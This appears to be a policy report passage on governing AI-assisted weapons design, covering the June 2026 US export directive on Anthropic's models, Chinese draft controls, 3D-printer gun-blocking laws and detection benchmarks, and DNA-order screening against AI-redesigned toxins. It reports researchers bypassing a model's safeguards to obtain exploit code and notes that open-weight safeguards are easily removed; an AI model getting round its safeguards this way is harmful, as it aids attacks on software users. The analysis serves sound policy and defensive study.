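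Training-data labels are a better guide to a program's purpose when it recognises targets than when it designs weapons. The small model that Simonds trained to design rockets learned from thousands of simulated flights rather than labelled pictures. If someone repeated that training with a missile simulator, an export official would have to examine the simulator and the rule for scoring each design to work out the model's purpose.

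Any such rule would be hard to enforce because models cross borders as files, not as goods that customs officers can inspect, and authorities may need digital forensics to prove that anyone sent one. SIPRI wants governments to publish guidance on how they interpret the tests, add entries for specific sensitive AI technologies such as facial recognition, and say which uses should trigger controls. It also warns that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development. An entry for models trained specifically to design missiles might work, but an entry for any model that can write flight code would cover all five models in the drone tests and presumably most others of similar ability.

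### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), reposting a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick required the company to get a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, abroad or inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

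Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address suggests where a user is, but it can't distinguish a German student in Boston from an American one. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans the order did not restrict. Its older models stayed available.

Over the following weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. One question was whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government.

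The Commerce Department allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the licence requirements later. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

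### Why the government acted

Reuters saw a copy of the letter. According to its report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic says he gave no details.

The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws, and that in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this could make a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

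Officials may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers from that center agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. Strong safeguards can still be too weak for an unusually dangerous model, but outsiders can't judge whether Fable's were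 too weak without seeing the evaluation.

None of these accounts mentions missiles, drones or any other physical weapon. The remedy was also specific to hacking. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would also block ordinary coding requests more often.

### Is using a model online an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence from then on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but that a ban covering all foreigners was unprecedented.

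Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two powers that Lutnick cited. One is a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That rule is a poor basis for an order that also covered Canadians. The other is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that law's interagency and public notice process. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters, unlike licences, don't need other departments' approval.

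Even if both powers applied, Commerce would have to show that using a model online is an export. The user sends a prompt and gets text back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the House passed a Remote Access Security Act in January because existing law had not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of US software.

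Commerce's best reply is probably that anyone who can use a model can copy part of its ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, slowly and imperfectly, and the EAR still let a company give compiled programs to foreigners inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't justify controlling compiled code there, it is hard to see why distillation should justify controlling model access.

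Model weights fit export law much better, as Rozenshtein notes. For a closed model, however, controlling the weights would affect only foreign employees who handle them, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The government could instead control particular answers, but Lutnick's letter did not name any controlled items that the models could help someone build.

Commerce dropped the controls a week after Legion sued, so these questions remain open. The episode still gives the government leverage, because developers that ignore its voluntary process may get a letter imposing controls. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that process, which is set out in the president's June executive order. It lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump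 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

### Two tests for restricting a model

Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a model needs controls. One is an added-risk test, which measures whether the model would let an adversary do materially more than they already can with what is available elsewhere. The other is a capability test, which measures only whether the model has a sensitive ability.

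The best case for the added-risk test is that restricting a widely available ability hurts American companies and their allies but barely hinders a determined adversary. Anthropic made this kind of argument in defence of Fable. The best case for the capability test is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and by the time officials can prove that a model adds something new, it may be too late to stop the spread.

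The two tests would give different results when applied to the drone experiments. Anyone can already download Kimi K3, which was not far behind Opus 5 at dropping payloads on a still target, so restricting Opus 5 for that ability would achieve little. The case for restricting Opus 5 is much stronger for hitting a parked car, where Kimi K3 was far worse than Opus 5. A capability test could cover all five models, even Sonnet 5, unless officials set a minimum score.

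The added-risk test can miss gradual progress. Suppose each new model raises the hit rate by five percentage points, and officials treat only a rise of at least ten points as material. After ten releases the rate has risen by 50 points, yet no model has failed the test. Officials could avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools available in a particular year. But the test would then restrict some abilities that have since become common, which it was meant to avoid.

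The added-risk test also takes more work, because officials need to know what every other good model in the world can do. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the capability test simply because it is easier to run. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models before release, but there is no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

Whether a government should restrict a model early or wait for evidence should depend partly on whether a mistake can be reversed. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours, so a government can usually let a closed model operate while it collects evidence, even though users keep the answers they already have. It can't withdraw model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument for acting early is therefore much stronger for the release of weights than for an online service such as Fable.

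### The US rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations to the export control list. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reports that BIS argued that sending such a model anywhere outside the United States, even to an ally, would raise the risk that China or another country of concern would get it.

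The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. It therefore combined a size limit with a kind of test for whether a closed model added risk beyond that of open-weight models. As open-weight models improved, the controls would have covered fewer closed ones.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally do so until 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the rule, states that the government never enforced it. An unenforced control on model weights was apparently still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but it would not have helped him much because ordinary users of Fable never received the weights.

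The November rule instead requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS gives weapon design as a reason for this rule, saying adversaries could use advanced AI to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons".

Chips are easier to control than models. The think tank R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track goods by serial number but can't track software that way. This is a good argument for controlling chips, but it's too broad for closed models, since Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint in June. Chip controls can slow the training of future models, but they can't recall a model that is already public.

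### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. An announcement from its commerce and science ministries, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the country's export catalogue. The public could comment until 15 November.

China has proposed banning some AI technology exports and requiring licences for others. The proposed bans cover AI-driven tools for generating malicious code, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. These entries classify a model by its training data or purpose, as SIPRI's approach does.

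Another threshold is based on model size. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that China would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion, about a third of that. Size is a poor guide to weapons ability, because the rocket-design model that outscored Simonds's human designer was nearly 300 times smaller than the threshold.

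The draft has broad exemptions. It does not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. A company that wants to open-source a restricted model gets an automatic licence, which a ministry spokesperson told Xinhua lets it export practically as soon as it reports. Foreigners can also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence.

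| Measure | Models covered | Online use by foreigners | Sending weights abroad | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025, never enforced | Closed models above 10²⁶ training calculations | Outside the rule | Licence, with exceptions for some allied companies | Exempt |
| US letter, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence for every foreign national | Licence | Both models were closed |
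| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Includes models above 2 trillion parameters | Outside the draft | Licence, automatic in some cases | Past releases exempt, automatic licence for new ones |

One part of the Chinese plan is already in force. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner or license it for use abroad, and must name the recipient and the intended use. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for open releases, according to a state media account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The requirement to name a recipient suits a sale better than an open release, which is available to anyone.

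The draft would therefore do little to stop a foreign rocket cell from using a Chinese model. The cell could ask for guidance code through an app or download an open-weight model. The spokesperson said one aim was to keep dangerous technology from hostile groups, but the example they gave was malicious code that could attack government and defence systems.

### Models that anyone can download

Managed access, nationality checks and bans depend on a company that can refuse service, so they don't work on an open-weight model running on a private computer. CFG notes that removing such a model's safeguards takes little money or effort, and that users can weaken them by accident when they retrain the model for another purpose.

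Licence terms don't reliably prevent misuse. According to CFG, people reportedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's terms forbade it. Even if one developer withholds a dangerous model, a rival can release a similar one, because there is no common standard for deciding which models are safe to release.

Governments have tended to restrict open models less than closed ones. The US and Chinese measures on model weights both make exceptions for open models, and export law's usual exemptions for published material often apply to them too. The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but not those that pose systemic risks.

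There are good reasons for these exemptions. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model in ways that a closed service doesn't allow, and a student whom no university will vouch for can still use it. A US ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge, though the argument is weaker for weights than for source code, because few people learn ideas by reading billions of numbers. Oddly, though, the exemptions mean that a company may need a licence to send a model to one foreign laboratory but not to publish its weights for anyone to download.

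A ban in one country would also leave foreign models available. Kimi K3 is Chinese, and an American law couldn't delete the copies people already have. A ban might still delay the public release of the best American models, and the delay would matter more if those models were well ahead of the Chinese ones.

CFG proposes tiered release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights only with credible evidence that people can manage the risks. More dangerous models would stay closed or go to fewer users. This fits the capability test reasonably well, since the developer has to show that the model is safe before publishing the weights, which is irreversible.

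Evidence about weapon design would have to come from testing a version of the model without its safeguards, because a hostile user would run that version. Testers should also give the model some extra training, as Simonds did, because a hostile group could do the same. If the model failed the tests, the developer could offer it only as an online service for a year and then test it again. By then, other public models might have caught up, or people might have built better defences against drones.

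Tiered release would work much better if China took part. China's proposed automatic licences would make open releases easy, but companies would still have to report each release to the ministry. Officials could then ask for test results without banning open-weight models.

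## Do controls on guns, printers and machine tools reach AI-designed parts?

An open-weight model on a private computer can produce a design file without any company seeing the request, but making the part still takes a machine, material and often another firm's help. Governments have regulated pieces of this process for decades, though most of their rules concern guns or high-precision factories. The rules work better against copies of known gun designs than against new shapes, and the new state laws on 3D printers don't cover drones or rockets.

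### From a design file to a finished part

Until recently, someone who wanted to print a gun part would have looked for the file on a website, so the site's owner had the first chance to stop them. Thingiverse, a large library of free designs, bans functional guns and critical gun parts and now uses AI to find them, according to 3DTested.

Someone who can have an AI model generate a design file doesn't need to download one from a website. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, searched three design-sharing sites for 83 objects, including weapons, gun parts and restricted keys. They found something broadly similar for 86% of them but an exact match for only 42%. They also gave pictures of such objects to six image-to-3D models, which turn a picture into a printable shape. The results averaged about 3 out of 5 for keeping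 the dangerous features, a score that meant the proportions were right but the fine detail was blurred. In tests of commercial services, only three requests (0.28%) triggered a moderation warning.

The next chance to intervene is at the slicer, the program that divides the shape into layers and writes instructions for the printer. The company that makes the slicer or the printer could check the shape at this point. Someone without a suitable machine can send the file to a custom-parts firm, whose staff could refuse the job. Sellers of materials are less able to tell what a buyer will make, since the same spool of plastic can become a toy or a gun frame. Export control lists do cover a few specialised materials, such as maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in missiles and uranium centrifuges.

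A licensing authority may never hear of an AI-designed gun part, because US federal law requires a licence to make guns as a business but generally lets people make their own without one. Eleven states prohibit 3D-printed guns in most cases and six more require serial numbers, according to figures from the campaign group Everytown cited in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026). Someone who prints a gun in secret won't apply for a serial number, so some legislators want to control the files and the printers as well.

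### Printable guns and export law

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department told the company to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export of technical data under the ITAR. The company complied, but copies were already circulating. It sued the department in 2015 on free-speech and other grounds.

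Two courts refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. In June 2018, the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the company publish the files. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July, the day before the planned release, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the release. In another order that August, Lasnik pointed out that export law kept the files off the open internet but still let the company mail or email them within the United States. Wilson began selling them to American customers the next day.

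In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments issued rules moving most non-automatic guns, and the files for making them, from the ITAR to the EAR. The EAR normally don't control files published on a public website, so Commerce wrote an exception for some gun files. A posted file stays under control if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool and would produce a complete gun or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. States sued again and a judge kept the files under the ITAR, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2021. Files for parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun stayed under the ITAR throughout.

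The exception concerns files posted on the internet, so it doesn't apply to a file that an AI system makes for one user. The ordinary export controls still apply to that file because nobody has published it. Sending it to a user in Brazil would be an export that normally needs a licence, but sending it to an American in Ohio would not be an export, just as mailing the Liberator files wasn't. Export law therefore doesn't cover domestic customers, the people most state gun laws are about.

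Some states have tried to close this gap. New York has made it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without state and federal gun licences, according to Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Washington's HB 2320, signed in March 2026, regulates both the making of printed guns and their digital blueprints, according to The Seattle Medium's *Gov. Ferguson Signs Bill Targeting 3D-Printed ‘Ghost Guns’* (2026). California allows civil suits against anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code, and makes it a crime to knowingly or wilfully aid or prompt someone else's unlawful manufacture of guns. A website owner who hosts a folder of pistol designs would struggle to deny knowing about it, but an AI company has a better defence if no employee ever saw the file.

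### Laws that would make printers refuse

New York was the first state to ban the sale or delivery of 3D printers without "blocking technology", which must check every job and stop any that would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The legislature passed the measure as part of the state budget, by 39 votes to 22 in the Senate and 93 to 47 in the Assembly, according to NRA-ILA's *New York* (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 May 2026. The definitions in New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) also cover machines that cut material away under computer control, so the law treats a computer-controlled milling machine as a printer.

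A working group of experts must first recommend standards. If it decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write rules until the group changes its mind. The state may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized guns, and share it with printer makers and software developers under safeguards against misuse.

California followed in September. An earlier draft would have required every printer on sale to be on a state list (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026). The final text instead depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026). The state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard that shows blocking is feasible. If there is none by July 2029, the department can stop looking. Legislators also dropped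 a plan to criminalize disabling the blocker in order to make guns (drafts collected in CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026).

Washington's legislature also considered a printer bill, but it stalled, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) is the most specific about how the check would work. The check could run inside the printer, or the printer could work with only one slicer that contains the check. The printer could also accept files from several approved slicers, each of which would have to prove its identity. The software would compare every job with a database of gun files commonly shared online and look for modified versions of them.

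| | New York | California | Washington HB 2321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed May 2026 | Signed September 2026 | Stalled |
| What printers must refuse | Guns, unfinished frames, major components and machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion parts | Guns, unfinished frames and machine-gun conversion parts |
| Start of the sales ban | About mid-2029 if officials use all the time allowed | One year after state guidance, which depends on ASTM | July 2027, as proposed |
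| Main exemption | Buyers with both state and federal gun licences | Printers used only for entertainment props | Licensed gun manufacturers |

These laws don't yet require printers to block any print job. If ASTM published its standard in June 2029, California's ban might not start until mid-2032. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that existing printers are exempt in California, so people can keep the ones they have. However, the law's wording seems to forbid selling them second-hand once the ban begins.

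Supporters of blockers are mainly concerned with people who download a file and print it as is, not with skilled engineers. Everytown cites the 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns found in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. A blocker that stopped only unmodified copies might have been a real obstacle to that person, depending on how much they knew.

### Measured detection rates

Researchers have worked on detecting 3D-printed guns since at least 2018. Li, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, trained a program to tell guns from other objects in tiny pictures of 3D models, and it was right 98.16% of the time. *C3PO* (2018) proposed that a printer could recognise a weapon either by reconstructing its shape from the instructions before printing, or by monitoring the object during printing and stopping once the software identified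 a weapon with enough certainty. Both methods are easier to apply to a whole pistol than to a single part.

The best published figures come from Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*. The researchers collected designs for 28 devices that convert Glock pistols into machine guns, then altered the files in ways that kept them printable. They tested four detectors on roughly 4,000 altered files and 1,000 ordinary shapes. The best detector, which calculates how a shape would naturally vibrate, missed only two device files, raised no false alarms, and took about a tenth of a second per file. Two neural networks did nearly as well. Exact file matching, which the researchers call the industry's usual method, did no better than chance.

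A clean run on 1,000 ordinary shapes is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 1,000 tries is

(1 − p)^1000

which is still about 5% when p is 0.3%. The true rate could therefore plausibly be that high, and 0.3% of 10 million harmless print jobs is 30,000 wrongly blocked ones. The Columbia researchers want a rate below 1 in 10,000, or fewer than 1,000 of those jobs, and say they would need 10 to 100 times more data to guarantee it.

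The detectors also had an easy task, which was to match files against 28 known devices. Liu and colleagues tested whether filters could tell if a picture or shape was dangerous in general, and the results were much worse. Off-the-shelf image filters caught between 0% and 27% of the harmful pictures. A filter trained for the task did far better, but it wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless lookalikes. Combining filters at several stages cut the surviving harmful shapes to less than 1%, but it also blocked 11% of harmless ones. The test set contained many lookalikes, so the share of harmless shapes blocked would probably be lower among ordinary customers, but even 1% would frustrate many people printing ordinary objects such as door handles.

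### New shapes and ordinary-looking parts

Exact matching reduces each file to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known gun files. Changing one point on the surface produces a different hash, even if the part works as before. Comparing shapes instead of hashes solves that problem, but only if the library contains the original design. The Columbia researchers concede that their detectors would miss an entirely new design.

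This may be tolerable while people design the guns, because few people can design a gun and many copy those designs. Once a new design spreads online, officials can add it to the library. But an AI system could make a different design for every user, and officials wouldn't find a design that its user never shared. No public test shows how well AI systems can do this for guns. Judging by the results for rockets and wings, many of the designs would need physical testing and revision before they worked.

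A new part for an existing gun has to fit that gun, so a detector can look for the features that make it fit. A device that converts a Glock must fit the Glock's mechanism, so some of its surfaces need the right size and spacing, whatever the rest looks like. The software company 3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University are developing a detector, and Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* recommends training it on labelled features of this kind instead of on whole models. That might catch a new converter for an existing pistol, but it wouldn't help much with a gun that was new throughout.

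Judging what a part does from its shape is harder still. Weinberg (2026), who oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, points out that the switch for a gun's safety looks much like a switch for a door. Even expensive engineering software can't determine whether a spring belongs in a door, a shock absorber or a catapult, because that depends on what the spring connects to, which the file for a single part doesn't include. 3D Printing Journal's *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns* considers having the slicer simulate whether a part could withstand the forces in a gun. This would slow printing and might also flag a sturdy bracket.

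An AI system that helped design the part may have much more information about it than the printer does, because the user may have told it what the part was for. For new designs, checking the conversation is therefore likely to be more accurate than checking the part's shape, as long as someone other than the user runs the model.

### Objections from engineers and rights groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains in *Print Blocking Won't Work* that a printer follows movement instructions and has no model of the whole object. The file for one plain rectangular part ran to more than 173,000 lines. Many printers have too little computing power to rebuild the shape from those lines, so to block prints, the maker would have to send each job to a remote server or lock the printer to one slicer, the software that turns a design into instructions. Sending jobs to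 a server exposes private and commercial designs, and it fails for manufacturers that legally have to work offline. Locking the printer to one slicer ties owners to a company that may raise its prices or go out of business.

People who defend blocking often compare it to the systems that stop office printers from copying banknotes. Weinberg replies that a few companies make most paper printers and discourage customers from altering them, whereas desktop 3D printers grew out of open-source projects and their owners expect to modify them. Schneier (*3D Printer Surveillance*, 2026) compares blocking to digital locks on films and music, which also tried to stop general-purpose computers from doing one thing. Even Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, who supports the New York and California measures, told Lieb that blocking is "not going to work".

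An EFF director also raised the risk of false alarms, giving Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a conversion device. The group fears that once every printer checks every job, companies will ask for blocks on spare parts and copyrighted shapes. The National Rifle Association objects on constitutional grounds and says the measures restrict only people who obey the law.

Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, goes further and predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard, because reliable detection is impossible. That seems too strong after the Columbia results, since a standard could cover known designs and their disguised versions without covering new ones. It is less certain that California would accept such a limited standard as proof of feasibility. The critics have a stronger case about skilled users and new shapes,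 and AI design would make new shapes more common.

These laws would do little about most of the weapons in Anthropic's cases. A New York printer that blocked pistol frames would still print an arm for an attack drone or a fin for a guided rocket, because neither is a gun part. Adding drone parts to the library wouldn't work, because farmers' drones use the same arms and those would be blocked too.

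### Export controls on machine tools and metal printers

Export controls on machine tools mostly depend on how capable the machine is and who will receive it, while gun laws cover what it produces. The Wassenaar lists cover computer-controlled lathes, mills and grinders according to how many axes they can move at once and how closely they return to the same position. For many smaller machines, the threshold for returning to position is about a thousandth of a millimetre. A separate list for nuclear suppliers has generally looser limits.

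In September 2024 the United States added some metal printers to its own export control list. The entry covers machines that melt metal with a laser, an electron beam or an electric arc in a vacuum or protective gas, but only if they also monitor the build and correct it automatically as it proceeds. It applies whether the machine prints rocket engines or dental crowns, and it does not cover hobbyists' plastic printers.

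Some makers can also control a machine tool after they sell it. Japan's DMG Mori fits its machines with sensors that lock them after a move until the company has checked the new location. The lock works against a buyer who passes the machine on to a missile factory, but it can't reveal what a buyer makes in the approved building.

Machine controls are useful against AI-designed parts because they don't depend on recognising the design. If a missile part needs a very precise machine, it needs one whether its shape is new or old. A programme without that machine has to find another supplier or accept a worse part. But the controls don't restrict sales within the exporting country, and they don't reach weapons that ordinary workshops can make, such as small drones, which need no part accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre.

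The operator's skill also limits what someone can make, at least for now. In engineering tests by Gao and colleagues, the models did worst at writing instructions for machine tools, so someone who buys a good mill and relies on a model to run it may ruin many parts.

### What custom-parts firms check

A custom-parts firm machines or prints parts from its customers' designs. A customer typically sends a design file and specifies the material, quantity and delivery address. The firm's software checks that its machines can make the shape, then quotes a price. The firm doesn't need to know what the part is for, so a bracket for a camera and a bracket for a warhead can go through the same process.

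Most checks on customers come from legal requirements. Xometry, an American marketplace for custom manufacturing, asks customers to mark jobs that fall under export controls so that it can restrict who sees the drawings. This helps defence contractors comply with the law, but it relies on customers telling the truth. Firms must also avoid customers under sanctions. An American company that makes items on the Munitions List must register with the State Department even if it never exports anything, which gives it a reason to ask about suspicious drawings.

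Gun law is stricter for machine shops than for people working at home. In 2015 the federal agency that licenses gunmakers ruled that a shop needs a licence to turn customers' metal blanks into frames or receivers, even if the customer presses the button on the shop's machine. But staff can follow the rule only if they recognise the part, and a new AI-made design might look unfamiliar even to a machinist who knows guns.

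In the fabrication tests by Liu and colleagues, a printed key for a luggage lock was too weak to turn, so the researchers had a local locksmith copy it in metal, and the copy worked. A single case with one locksmith is little evidence of how often such businesses refuse. Custom-parts firms don't appear to have published figures on how many weapon parts they detect or miss. Those figures would be more useful than another laptop test, because staff at a real firm can ask questions, which a detector can't do.

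A sensible check would start with the few risky jobs, such as gun frames, known conversion devices and parts in missile-grade materials. For these, the firm could ask what the part attaches to and who will use the finished product. Asking every customer would be slow and would expose trade secrets, and many customers would go to a competitor that asked nothing. A legal minimum for all firms would give them less reason to switch.

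### When an AI agent places the orders

An AI agent can request quotes, compare suppliers and place orders with little help. The Moscow procurement manager had automated part of this work with Claude, although a person still ran the business. None of Anthropic's published weapons cases describes an agent buying parts on its own initiative.

Companies often divide work among suppliers for ordinary reasons such as price, and an AI agent makes this much less tedious. Dividing the work means each firm sees a smaller share of the product. A firm can still refuse a part it recognises as coming from a gun, but if every part looks ordinary, nobody in the supply chain has enough information to object, however carefully each firm checks its own drawing.

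Agents also weaken checks that depend on conversation. A machinist may become suspicious if a nervous customer is vague about what a part is for. An agent can answer fluently straight away, even if its user has misled it about the part's purpose. Suppliers should therefore rely more on facts they can confirm independently, such as a company's registration or a named engineer at a known address.

The agent's operator may be the only one who can see all the orders together. An AI company that runs a closed model could look for a pattern across an account's purchases, much as Anthropic's investigators connected the Moscow enquiries with the briefings. An open-weight model on a private computer may have no outside operator. Suppliers could pool their records instead, but customers would object to competitors learning what they were building. An independent body would therefore have to hold the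 data and reveal only serious matches.

Legal responsibility is also hard to assign when an AI agent orders a part. California's rules on helping to make guns depend on knowledge or wilfulness. If the agent picked the design, chose the supplier and paid, its user could claim not to have known what it was buying. Suppliers could require a named person to approve each order for a sensitive part and take responsibility for its use. This wouldn't stop a determined liar, but it would identify a person whom the supplier could contact and a prosecutor could charge.

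## What does DNA-order screening show about checking AI designs?

Companies that make DNA to order have been checking their customers' designs for about twenty years, far longer than printer makers have. They sell chains of chemical units called nucleotides, joined in the order the customer specifies. Cells can use such a chain as instructions for making a protein, so someone who has designed a protein with AI usually needs the matching DNA to produce it. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call DNA synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical instructions.

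DNA-order screening began voluntarily. Scientists built a virus from chemicals in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private organisations had written screening software for DNA suppliers, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

### From order to shipment

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Synthesis screening starts with software that compares this string with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Many different strings can encode the same protein, so the software also works out which protein the order would produce and compares that. If the resemblance is close enough, the software flags the order for review.

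The supplier also checks the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes staff checking the customer's identity, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research purpose is plausible. Someone at the company then decides whether to make the DNA, perhaps after asking the customer to explain the order. A flagged order may be innocent, because vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses, and harmless microbes share genes with harmful ones.

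Suppliers can have all these steps in place and still perform badly. In an FBI-approved test published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, set a goal in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that 90% of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030.

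Monrad and colleagues also want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by then. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has long said that its members, who agree to screen, account for about 80% of the world's capacity. But a few large companies can hold most of the capacity, and a malicious buyer needs only one small supplier that doesn't check.

### Redesigned toxins

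Screening software checks whether ordered DNA resembles known threats, and AI can reduce that resemblance. Protein design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, which largely determines what it does. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether suppliers' software would recognise DNA encoding the redesigned proteins. The team included researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and companies that write screening software.

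Researchers used freely available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, then ran the variants through four programs that screen DNA orders. Thousands got through. After the developers updated their software, the programs flagged, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 97% figure excludes variants that probably wouldn't work.

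The researchers also relied on software to judge which variants were "most likely to work". It estimated whether each variant would fold into much the same shape as the original, but they didn't make any of the toxic variants to check. A protein can have the right shape and still not function. If most of the variants wouldn't have worked, the original gap was less dangerous than it looked. But some of the variants the researchers set aside could work despite the predictions, in which case 97% is too high.

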